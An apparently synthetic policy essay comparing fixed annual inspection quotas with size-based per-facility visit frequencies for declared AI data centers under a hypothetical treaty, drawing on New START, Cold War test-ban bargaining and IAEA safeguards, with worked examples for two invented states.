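# Fixed Annual Quotas or Per-Facility Visit Frequencies for Inspecting Declared AI Data Centers

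## Declared data centers, routine inspections and the two rules

Parties to a treaty limiting AI development would need a way to check each other's compliance. Many proposals would send inspectors to data centers, which house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. The treaty would then have to specify how many visits a state must accept. An annual quota caps the total number of inspections a state must accept on its territory each year. A frequency rule sets the number of visits per year for each site, based on its size or computing capacity. Some designs combine the two, or use visits to supplement permanent monitoring.

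If inspectors visit too rarely, a violator has time to act between visits, but visiting too often gives the inspecting side a constant pretext for access to a rival's most valuable computing sites. Few authors have written about the choice between fixed annual quotas and per-facility visit frequencies, so much of the case for either rule has to come from older arms-control treaties and arithmetic.

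### Where the talks stand

As of late November 2026, no AI treaty with inspections appears to be in force, and governments have announced nothing close to one. In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Washington's preferred term for AI), due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither arrangement has an enforcement or verification mechanism, and both are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The incident channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi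 meeting* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Trump came home and announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what they would contain or when they would be negotiated. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions inspections.

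The White House accord on superintelligence is a voluntary agreement with leading American AI companies. It commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November by a joint Chinese and Western team (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways of checking AI commitments. The team cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that mutually acceptable arrangements still need research and testing.

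### Why a treaty would count chips

The drafters of such a treaty usually worry about a very capable model, or the training run that produces it. A training run is the continuous use of many chips to produce or further train one AI model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform. The European Union's AI Act already applies extra obligations to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A treaty could forbid runs above a FLOP threshold or require a licence for them.

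Inspectors cannot determine a FLOP total by examining a finished model, and current science lets them learn little else from it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. It focuses instead on "compute", the computing power used in training, for five reasons. First, frontier AI requires it, and the amount needed for training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are physical, and outsiders can detect them. Third, a government can withhold chips, but it cannot easily withhold data or algorithms once somebody has copied them. Fourth, chips can be counted and their speed measured. Fifth, about 90 percent of the most advanced chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, so a verification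 system would need the cooperation of relatively few parties.

Existing rules mostly rely on developers to report their training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical means of checking those reports. Inspections would fill part of that gap.

There is some dispute about whether it is better to track data centers or chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction of them hold AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge chips, so the members of a treaty could track each new chip from the factory onward. They also expect advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across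 separate locations, to let many data centers act as one. A determined state might spread a forbidden run over clusters of around 5,000 chips each, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

Fixed annual quotas and per-facility visit frequencies both count visits to sites, but a treaty is meant to account for a country's total stock of chips, which can be moved between sites. A visit is most useful when it confirms one entry in a complete inventory of those chips.

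### What a state would declare

A declared data center is a site that a state has reported under the treaty, including its location and AI chips. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, each state reports where its AI data centers are, identifies and counts the chips inside, and keeps a registry of each chip's owner and location. Operators must update the registry when they sell or move chips.

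The first declaration would be the hardest, because millions of AI chips were already in circulation when they wrote and, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked the chips centrally. A state that wanted to cheat would have its best opportunity then, by leaving chips off the initial list.

Chips differ in speed, so counting them is a misleading way to measure a site's computing capacity. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and networking, but a rule that sorts sites by capacity needs something like it.

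### What inspectors could do on site

The inspectorate is the body that carries out inspections, either the other party's officials or an international organisation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could check at a data center. They could match the chips' unique identifiers against the declared inventory, confirm that the site uses only approved models, and work out whether total computing power stays under an agreed limit. They could also look for physical signs of tampering and read activity logs and training records, if the chips keep any.

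Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample of chips, so inspectors would not need to check every one. Suppose a site declares 200,000 chips and 1 percent of them, 2,000, are missing. An inspector who looks for 300 serial numbers drawn at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If only 30 chips are missing, the same chance takes about 19,000 checks. A small sample can therefore detect large removals but will rarely detect small thefts, which is probably tolerable, since 30 chips are too few to train a frontier model.

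Extra chips are harder to detect than missing ones, because checking the serial numbers on the list won't lead an inspector to a locked room full of undeclared hardware. Wasil and colleagues name concealed hardware and doctored logs as the two obvious ways to beat an inspection. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to walk the whole building, and perhaps compare its power supply with what the declared chips should draw.

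Inspectors could also check how the operator has wired the chips together. Scher and Thiergart discuss dividing a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything outside. Such a pod can still answer users' text queries, but it cannot exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the arrangement without seeing the operator's code, which matters because code and model weights may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The slow links would also hamper legitimate work that needs more bandwidth, such as handling images or video.

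All of this describes the site on the day of the visit. To learn what happened between visits, the inspectorate needs a persistent record, such as a tamper-evident log, seal or camera recording. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses seals that each have a unique identifier and show whether anyone has opened them. Seals and cameras can show that chips stayed where they were, but they reveal little about what the chips computed. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect an unauthorised training run only if treaty rules required chips to keep activity logs in some form.

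Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Of the six meant for verification, only physical inspection is rated "currently deployable". More sophisticated alternatives, such as cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed, still need basic development. The main weakness he identifies is that inspections are labour-intensive and "cannot provide continuous monitoring".

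The "deployable" rating calls for a little caution. It is based on other authors' judgement that there is no technological hurdle and on long experience with nuclear sites, not on a trial between rival states at a working AI data center. Ansari also cites Wasil and colleagues as thinking that inspection methods need some further research, though no breakthrough. A treaty could start with counting chips and checking seals, but the rating does not cover everything an auditor might want. The strictest level of AI auditing in the literature he reviews adds destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring designed to catch active deception, and its own proponents thought it was not yet feasible.

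### Routine and challenge inspections

A routine inspection follows the treaty's ordinary schedule and requires no accusation. A challenge inspection is one that a party demands because of a specific suspicion, and it can take place at a declared or an undeclared site. Wasil and colleagues model challenge inspections on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members can call for an inspection at short notice. They distinguish both types from continuous monitoring, in which inspectors stay at a facility all the time.

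Quotas and frequency rules, as discussed here, apply to routine inspections of declared data centers. Secret sites have to be found through satellites, customs data, electricity records, informants and other intelligence sources, with a challenge inspection as the follow-up. The drafters of an annual quota still have to decide whether challenge inspections count toward it. If they do, the inspectorate has to hold some visits in reserve, which leaves fewer for routine inspections. If they do not, the quota no longer limits the total number of inspections the host must accept.

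### Three choices inside a rule

"Quota" and "frequency rule" are convenient names, but each bundles together three choices that drafters could make separately.

One difference between the rules is the unit they count. A treaty that counts visits by state lets the inspectorate choose where to go, so it can visit one site five times and never see another. A treaty that counts visits by site sets in advance how often inspectors go to each one. It also has to define a site, which is harder than it sounds because an operator with five buildings on one campus might prefer to call them one data center or five, depending on which the rule favors.

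An inspection rule can set a ceiling or a floor on the number of visits. A ceiling protects the host by limiting how many visits the inspectorate may make, but it would still be met if no visits took place. A floor protects everyone else by requiring a minimum number of visits, and on its own it doesn't limit how many more may follow. A quota is normally a ceiling, and the usual precedent is the US-Russian New START treaty, with its limit of 18 inspections a year. A frequency rule can be a floor, a ceiling or both, as in "at least two visits a year and at most six".

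The last choice is whether the number of inspections stays fixed or grows with the stock of data centers. A fixed quota of 20 inspections a year stays at 20 even if the host doubles its sites. Under a frequency rule, the national total rises automatically, because each new site adds its own visits and an expanded site may move into a class that gets more of them. But a national quota could also grow, for example if drafters allowed one inspection a year for every 50,000 H100-equivalents that a state declares. They could also put a fixed cap on the total under a frequency rule. The objection that quotas fall behind construction therefore applies only to fixed quotas, and drafters could meet it without setting visits per site.

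Coverage, the number of inspections per declared site per year, is a common measure for both rules. Twelve visits a year to a state with 60 sites give a coverage of 0.2. If the inspectorate visits the sites in turn, the monitoring interval (the time between two checks of the same site or chip stock) is one divided by the coverage, or five years. With 12 sites, the same 12 visits give a coverage of 1 and an interval of one year. But coverage is an average, and an inspectorate that favours big sites will leave some small ones uninspected for far longer.

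### Two invented states

The effects of a rule depend heavily on which data centers it applies to, so the example below uses fixed numbers for two invented states. Their sites come in only three sizes to keep the arithmetic simple. Capacities are in H100-equivalents.

| Site class | Capacity per site | Sites in State A | Capacity in State A | Sites in State B | Capacity in State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
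| Large | 200,000 | 6 | 1,200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Medium | 30,000 | 18 | 540,000 | 4 | 120,000 |
| Small | 3,000 | 36 | 108,000 | 7 | 21,000 |
| Total | | 60 | 1,848,000 | 12 | 341,000 |

State A has five times as many declared sites as State B and about 5.4 times the computing capacity. In both countries, a few sites hold most of the capacity. State A's six large sites are a tenth of its declared sites but hold 65 percent of its capacity, and a single data center holds 59 percent of State B's.

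Small sites make up 60 percent of State A's list but hold only about 6 percent of its capacity, so an inspectorate that chose sites purely at random would spend three in five visits on them. Ignoring them would also be risky. Together, State A's 36 small sites hold 108,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the capacity of one large site, and a state could use them for a single training run if distributed training works as well as Scher and Thiergart fear.

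## The case for a fixed annual number of inspections per state

A government that accepts inspections lets a rival's officials into buildings it would rather keep closed, so it will want to know how often they can come. Under a quota of 18 routine inspections a year, it knows before signing that it will not have to host more than that, however suspicious the other side becomes. That limit gives it some protection from abuse, and without one it might refuse inspections altogether.

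A single number is also easy to defend in a legislature. A senator can judge whether 18 visits are enough without learning how to convert older chips into H100-equivalents. Rival governments can accept the same number, so neither has to explain at home why it lets in more inspectors than it sends out. The inspectorate knows how many teams to train and pay for. An operator cannot change the total by splitting or merging sites on paper, although the definition of a site still affects how much one visit covers.

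The quota's best feature for catching cheats is probably that the inspectorate can choose where to go. If a rule gave every small data center exactly one visit a year, an operator inspected in March would know that inspectors would not return before January. Under a national quota with visits left, they could return the following week. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary in the New START negotiations, made a similar argument to the Senate in 2010. He expected inspections to deter cheating because each side would know that the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reported.

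### New START's 18 inspections

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, set an annual quota for inspections. One draft AI treaty already uses the same kind of quota, with a cap of 20 challenge inspections. New START's quota covered two types of inspection, which Article XI of the treaty defines mainly by place. Type One inspections took place at bases for intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and bombers. Type Two inspections took place at other listed facilities, where inspectors checked weapons that were not deployed and confirmed that the host had converted or destroyed the weapons it said it had. Inspectors could also visit formerly declared sites to check that nobody was misusing them.

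A Type One inspection also checked any non-deployed weapons at the base, so the split was not quite between deployed and non-deployed weapons, as summaries often describe it. Article XI sets no number of inspections and refers to a protocol for the procedures. The official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, lists an allowance of ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections for each side.

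The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that in a Type One inspection, the host first declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check. Ten such inspections a year covered ten missiles out of an arsenal of several hundred. If a host had lied about one missile in ten, ten random picks would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration (1 − 0.9^10). If it had lied about one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10 percent. The State Department thought the risk of detection could deter false declarations, which seems right for widespread lying.

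Both governments made full use of the quota. By October 2012, with about four months left in the treaty's second year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections for that year and Russia had used 12. The two sides eventually carried out 328 inspections in total, close to the 324 allowed over nine full treaty years at 36 a year.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, almost six years before the treaty expired, and discussions about resuming them failed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspections of its facilities, saying it had difficulty getting equal access to American ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no inspection regime to replace it, as Fox News'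 *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

There is no sign that the quota of 18 caused the collapse, and a host can keep inspectors out under a frequency rule too. But the precedent covers only the nine years when inspections worked, out of the fifteen the treaty was in force.

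### Why a small number could suffice

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) defended New START's inspection quota while the Senate was considering the treaty. START I, an earlier treaty, had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year across about 70 facilities in Russia and other former Soviet states. By 2010 there were only 35 facilities to inspect, all in Russia, so the annual number of inspections per facility rose from 0.4 to about 0.5 even though the quota fell.

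Supporters sometimes claimed more than this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted Admiral Mullen, then the top American military officer, as saying that New START provided "almost twice as many inspections per facility". The raw number of inspections per facility rose by less than a third. The increase is close to twofold only if each Type One inspection counts as two, because it gathered information that had taken two visits under START I. Counting this way fairly reflects what inspectors learned, but they still visited Russian sites only 18 times a year.

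Other measures also supported the 18 visits. Each missile, launcher and bomber carried a unique identifier, and each side had to notify the other when it moved one. The two governments exchanged updated data every six months. Article IV restricted weapons to certain kinds of places, and a missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between them. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left its plant at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch. Article X prohibited both sides from interfering with each other's satellites and from most kinds of concealment.

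American inspectors also began New START with existing data. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the treaty skipped the usual round of baseline inspections because visits under START I between 1994 and 2009 had already supplied that data. START I involved much more inspection work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, cites the hundreds of on-site inspections in START I's first few years as a precedent.

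In 2024, after inspections had stopped, the State Department had no Russian data either, but it still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty limits. It could not rule out that Russia had slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for part of the year, and it conceded that inspections would not have removed all of this doubt. This suggests that satellites and other intelligence were enough to rule out a large violation, and that inspections mattered most for small ones.

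This makes it hard to credit the quota with New START's record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the verification of New START, START I or the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. But it assessed whole verification systems, and there were few known attempts at serious cheating to test them.

### Which of these conditions hold for data centers

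The drafters can partly control the number of sites. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide and presumes that far fewer hold cutting-edge AI chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would reduce the number further by moving AI chips into declared, centralised facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would inspect only the largest clusters. With either approach, a country might have a few dozen sites to inspect, as Russia did.

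Detailed data exchanges also look achievable, since a registry of chips would serve the same purpose as New START's database. Baker sketches a version that also restricts chips to production plants, data centers, storage, disposal sites and time-limited transit between them, much as New START restricted the location of missiles. He presents this to show that nuclear methods could be adapted, and states that it is not a policy recommendation.

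Satellites would help less than they did with missiles, because finding a data center doesn't show what it is used for. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are, according to the draft treaty's commentary, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds infrared images and suppliers' records as ways to find hidden ones. But unlike a missile silo, a data center has no single obvious purpose. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, according to a second article in War on the Rocks, on verifying limits on AI.

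The biggest difference between missile and data center inspections is how quickly the findings go out of date. Changing the number of warheads on a missile takes physical work on a large object at a known base, while chips can be moved by truck. Switching a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model takes no physical work, so a visit in March gives little evidence of how the cluster is used in April unless the site keeps a persistent record. A small quota therefore suits a treaty based on chip counts much better than one that limits what the chips compute.

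Nobody has a baseline for the declared data centers. If each of State A's 60 data centers needed an initial inspection, a quota of 18 a year would take more than three years to cover them all, and the first results would be badly out of date by then. A low quota would work better if drafters allowed a separate round of baseline visits outside it.

### Three inspections or seven

A critic might ask where 18 comes from, and why it should be the right number for anything else. The United States and the Soviet Union had this argument in the early 1960s, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side wanted to know how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on the spot. (These visits were closer to challenge inspections than to routine ones, but the bargaining over a quota is still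 instructive.)

In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans suggested 20 inspections and the Soviets offered three. The following year the Soviets withdrew their offer, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, but would accept no more than two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their number to seven.

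In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, called the result a "complete impasse". Washington had considered settling for five or six inspections, but he saw no evidence that Moscow would agree. He proposed accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and asking for two more that the Americans could use only in the Kurile Islands. About 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred there, and the islands were remote and had no important military installations. Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as a quota of five for the whole country.

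He also suggested pooling the visits over five years, with 15 for the whole country and 10 for the Kuriles. No more than four of the 15 and three of the 10 could fall in any one year. Khrushchev would have kept his average of three a year for the country, and the Americans could have had up to seven inspections in a year when they needed them. In April the American and British ambassadors took a similar idea to Khrushchev, for 30 inspections over seven years according to a newspaper report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

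War on the Rocks concludes that three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical findings. The record mostly supports this. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Science did play some part, since better detection methods made it easier for the Americans to ask for fewer inspections. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 opinion piece in the Harvard Crimson, argued that by asking for only seven, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few.

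A defender of quotas can accept all this and reply that an agreed number is better than none. Three inspections a year might have exposed a secret underground test, while without an agreement there were no inspections and both countries could go on testing underground. This is a good reply, but it depends on the number having been the obstacle to an agreement. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and Wiesner was unsure whether the Soviets wanted a test ban at all. An agreed number could also do harm if it were too low to verify compliance and governments claimed to have verified it anyway.

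Wiesner's pooling idea would be easy to apply to data centers. Instead of 18 visits every year, a treaty could allow 90 over five years, with no more than 25 in any one year. The host would still know the most visits it could face, and the inspectorate could make more visits in a worrying year.

### A quota of 18 in the two invented states

With 18 inspections a year, inspectors would average 0.3 visits per site in State A and 1.5 in State B. If they took the sites in turn, they would return to each one every 40 months in State A and every eight months in State B. In State B, they could instead visit each of the 11 smaller sites once and still have seven visits for the large one.

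State A forces a choice, and the quota leaves it to the inspectorate. These are four ways to spend the 18 visits:

| Use of the 18 visits in State A | Visits per large site | Share of capacity visited at least once | Sites not visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the six large sites | 3 | 65% | 54 |
| One to each large site, 12 to medium sites | 1 | 84% | 42 |
| Two to each large site, six to others drawn at random | 2 | 69% on average | 48 |
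| 18 sites drawn at random from all 60 | 0.3 on average | 30% on average | 42 |

If inspectors visit only the large sites, they can reach each one every four months, but the 54 sites left out together hold 648,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice State B's entire stock. Operators who came to expect this pattern would know where to hide a forbidden training run.

Reserving six visits for random draws makes that far riskier. Each of the 54 smaller sites would have only a one in nine chance of a visit in a given year. But if State A spread a forbidden run across ten of them, there would be a 73 percent chance that inspectors would visit at least one of the ten that year. If it used all 36 of its small sites, the chance would be above 99 percent. These are the odds of a visit. To detect the run, inspectors would also have to arrive while it was under way or find a record of it afterwards.

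## The case for visit frequencies set by data center size

With only 18 visits for State A's 60 data centers, the inspectorate has to guess which sites matter. A frequency rule would settle most of those choices in the treaty text. If the treaty required 12 visits a year to every large data center, four to every medium one and one to every small one, State A would receive 180 routine inspections a year (72 to large sites, 72 to medium and 36 to small), and State B would receive 35. Inspectors would visit every declared site at least once a year and make monthly visits to the six sites that hold 65 percent of State A's capacity.

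The best argument for setting visit frequencies by data center size is that each site is guaranteed a minimum number of visits. An inspectorate with a quota can neglect an important site for years without breaking any rule, because it ran short of visits or because the host made that site unpleasant to visit. If the treaty sets a minimum for each site, the other members can check a list for missing visits. Visits also seem less accusatory when the treaty requires them. A host can treat 12 required visits to a large site as routine, but if inspectors choose to visit the same company's site five times under a quota, the host will reasonably assume that they suspect something.

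The total number of visits also changes with the number of declared data centers. If State A opened three more large data centers, its total would rise from 180 to 216 as soon as it declared them. The parties would not need to renegotiate the treaty, although the inspectorate would need more staff.

Part of the schedule's appeal is simply that it gives State A ten times as many visits as a quota of 18 would. An inspectorate with a quota of 180 could follow the same schedule, or depart from it when it had good reason. If the schedule were cut to 18 visits a year, inspectors would visit each large site 1.2 times a year, each medium site every two and a half years and each small site once a decade. A frequency rule guarantees how inspectors spread their visits among sites, but that can't make up for having too few visits.

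An exact schedule would also be predictable, but drafters could fix this by treating the numbers as minimums and letting inspectors return without warning. The host would then want a maximum too, perhaps three visits a year for a small site. Drafters should also set the longest permitted gap between visits, because "one visit per calendar year" allows a gap of almost two years if inspectors come in January of one year and December of the next.

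### How the IAEA limits its inspections

Nuclear safeguards provide the closest precedent. IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for its agreements with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calculates the maximum amount of routine inspection from the number, type and size of a state's nuclear facilities. Paragraph 79 covers the smallest ones and paragraph 80 covers the rest:

| Facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
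|---|---|
| Up to 5 effective kilograms of nuclear material | One inspection |
| Reactors and sealed stores above that amount | One sixth of a man-year (50 man-days) for each facility |
| Other facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E man-days, or 1.5 man-years (450 man-days) if that is more |
| All other facilities | One third of a man-year (100 man-days) plus 0.4 × E man-days |

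E is the facility's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. This unit puts materials of different sensitivity on one scale, roughly as H100-equivalents would for chips. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while a tonne of uranium enriched to 4 percent counts as 1.6. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the facility for up to eight hours, and a man-year is 300 man-days.

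The square root applies only to large amounts of the most sensitive materials. Up to 225 effective kilograms, the allowance stays at 450 man-days because the square-root formula gives no more than that. Above that amount, quadrupling the material doubles the allowance, from 900 man-days at 900 effective kilograms to 1,800 at 3,600.

These figures are a limited precedent for a data center frequency rule because they are all ceilings. Under paragraph 78, the IAEA must keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Paragraph 81 lists the factors that should determine the actual number, including how well the state keeps its own accounts and how independent the operators are from the people who keep them. INFCIRC/153 therefore supports scaling inspections by size, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum number for each facility, which is the main benefit of a frequency rule.

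The ceilings may not apply strictly to each site. For reactors and sealed stores, paragraph 80 sets a "maximum total" by adding up an allowance for each such facility in the state. Paragraph 82 lets a state ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities, which would hardly be necessary if each one had its own rigid limit. This arrangement resembles a national quota that grows with the nuclear industry.

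Paragraph 84 helps with the problem of predictable visits by letting the IAEA carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow this provision whether they chose fixed annual quotas or per-facility visit frequencies.

### Visits that grow more slowly than capacity

In the two invented states, a large data center has about 67 times the capacity of a small one. Under a square-root rule, it would receive about eight times as many visits, because √67 ≈ 8.2. A medium site has ten times the capacity of a small one and would receive about three times as many visits. The table compares the square-root rule with the 12-4-1 schedule and a proportional rule. All three give a small site one visit a year.

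| Rule | Visits per large site | Visits per medium site | Visits per small site | State A total | State B total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 8.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 142 | 28 |
| 12-4-1 schedule | 12 | 4 | 1 | 180 | 35 |
| Proportional | 67 | 10 | 1 | 616 | 114 |

Making visits strictly proportional to capacity looks excessive, since inspectors would arrive at each large site every five or six days, and stationing them there would be simpler. Under the 12-4-1 schedule, visits rise slightly faster than the square root of capacity but much more slowly than capacity itself. Attention therefore follows capacity only when visits are counted per site, because a large site gets six visits for every 100,000 H100-equivalents and a small site gets 33.

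Part of the value of a visit doesn't depend on the size of the site, because any visit can reveal a broken seal or a room missing from the floor plan. Inspectors can also handle a bigger inventory by staying longer or bringing more people, which is why the IAEA counts man-days. For limits on what chips compute, however, the treaty should count visits rather than man-days, because findings about a cluster's use quickly go out of date. Two inspectors who came every month would probably learn more than thirty who came on a single day.

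### What AI researchers have proposed

Several AI governance papers specify which sites inspectors should visit, but none of those discussed here seems to specify how often. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closest to a rule based on size. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. He would keep inspections narrow because he expects commercial objections to data center visits. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

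Belfield assumes that frontier training will stay concentrated in a few companies with enormous sites. On the trend he describes, a leading training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. If training does stay concentrated this way, inspecting only the top tier is reasonable. He acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if distributed training or better algorithms made such sites unnecessary.

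Scher and Thiergart are less willing to rely on this. They conclude that nobody can yet say whether a treaty would need to monitor data centers with more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think monitoring the world's 50 largest data centers might be enough if things go well, though they consider this the less likely outcome.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lowest threshold of these proposals. It prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips in those facilities, then make fewer inspections once tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of their work. Ansari mentions both periodic and surprise inspections, again without specifying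 an interval.

The numbers 12, 4 and 1 are therefore only illustrative. A defensible schedule would have to base the interval between visits on the shortest violation that inspectors hoped to catch.

Any schedule based on size also needs somebody to establish how big each site is. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a "Hardware Inventory Report" that could serve as the basis. Operators would confidentially list all the hardware at a data center, including chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems, much as states give the IAEA itemised lists of nuclear material. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low at present, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports.

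Inspectors would then have to check the lists. Wasil and colleagues list assessing a data center's size as one purpose of an inspection, and suggest that measuring its energy use could give an approximate figure for its computing power. But rough measurements may reveal only large discrepancies, and an operator just above a threshold needs to understate its size only slightly to move down a tier.

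### What counts as one data center

The biggest weakness of a frequency rule is that it depends on how a site is defined. Suppose large data centers start at 100,000 H100-equivalents and medium ones at 10,000, and a campus has five buildings with 40,000 each. The campus gets 12 visits if it counts as one large site, but 20 in total if each building counts as a separate medium site.

Buildings are easy to count, but a single cluster can span several of them. A campus is closer to what an engineer would consider one machine, although two companies may share a campus, or one company may own two campuses separated by a road. Counting by operator will not work, because if one cloud company owned all 60 of State A's data centers, the treaty would treat them as one very large site and the whole country would get 12 visits.

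INFCIRC/153 defines a facility partly by type, with a list that includes reactors and reprocessing plants, and partly by quantity, as any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. A data center treaty could copy the quantity threshold fairly easily, but the list would be harder to copy because AI data centers do not come in such distinct types.

Size tiers also give operators a reason to split data centers into sites just below a threshold, because the number of visits jumps at each one. A data center with 198,000 H100-equivalents would get 12 visits a year, but two with 99,000 each would get four apiece, or eight in total. Sites below the lowest threshold get no routine visits, however many of them a state has.

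Splitting a site does not always reduce the number of visits. An operator that split a large site into 67 small ones would receive 67 visits a year instead of 12. Under a square-root rule, which has no jumps, splitting a site into two equal halves always raises the total by about 41 percent. This removes the incentive to split but creates one to merge, since an operator could reduce its visits by declaring two neighbouring data centers as one. Either rule would need a firm definition of a site.

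Distributed training makes this much more than an administrative problem. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state that needs 100,000 H100s for a training run could put them all in one data center or spread them across 20, with 5,000 in each. Even if spreading them out cost 30 percent more, a government that had decided to violate a treaty could easily afford it. Google has already trained its Gemini models across multiple data centers, though over its own fast network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies the growing success of decentralised training as a challenge for verification.

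Under the 12-4-1 schedule, the single data center would get a visit every month, while each of the 20 smaller ones would get one a year. The smaller sites would receive more visits in total, 20 compared with 12, but each visit would reveal less. An inspector at any of them would find 5,000 busy chips, which is normal for a data center of that size, and could not tell from the declaration that the other 19 sites were being used for the same model.

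### Linked sites, lower thresholds and chip totals

The obvious reply is to count linked sites together. But drafters have to be careful about how they do it, because the simplest version makes things worse:

| Treatment of the 20 linked sites | Visits per year to the group |
|---|---|
| Each counts as a separate small site | 20 |
| All 20 count as one large site | 12 |
| Each gets the visits of a large site | 240 |
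| Each keeps its own visit, and inspectors may spend 12 more anywhere in the group | 32 |

The rule in the second row would reward a state for linking its data centers, and the one in the third would probably overwhelm the inspectorate. The last looks like the most reasonable compromise. It accounts for the group's ability to do the work of a large site, keeps the minimum for each location, and lets inspectors visit several of the sites in the same week and compare what they find.

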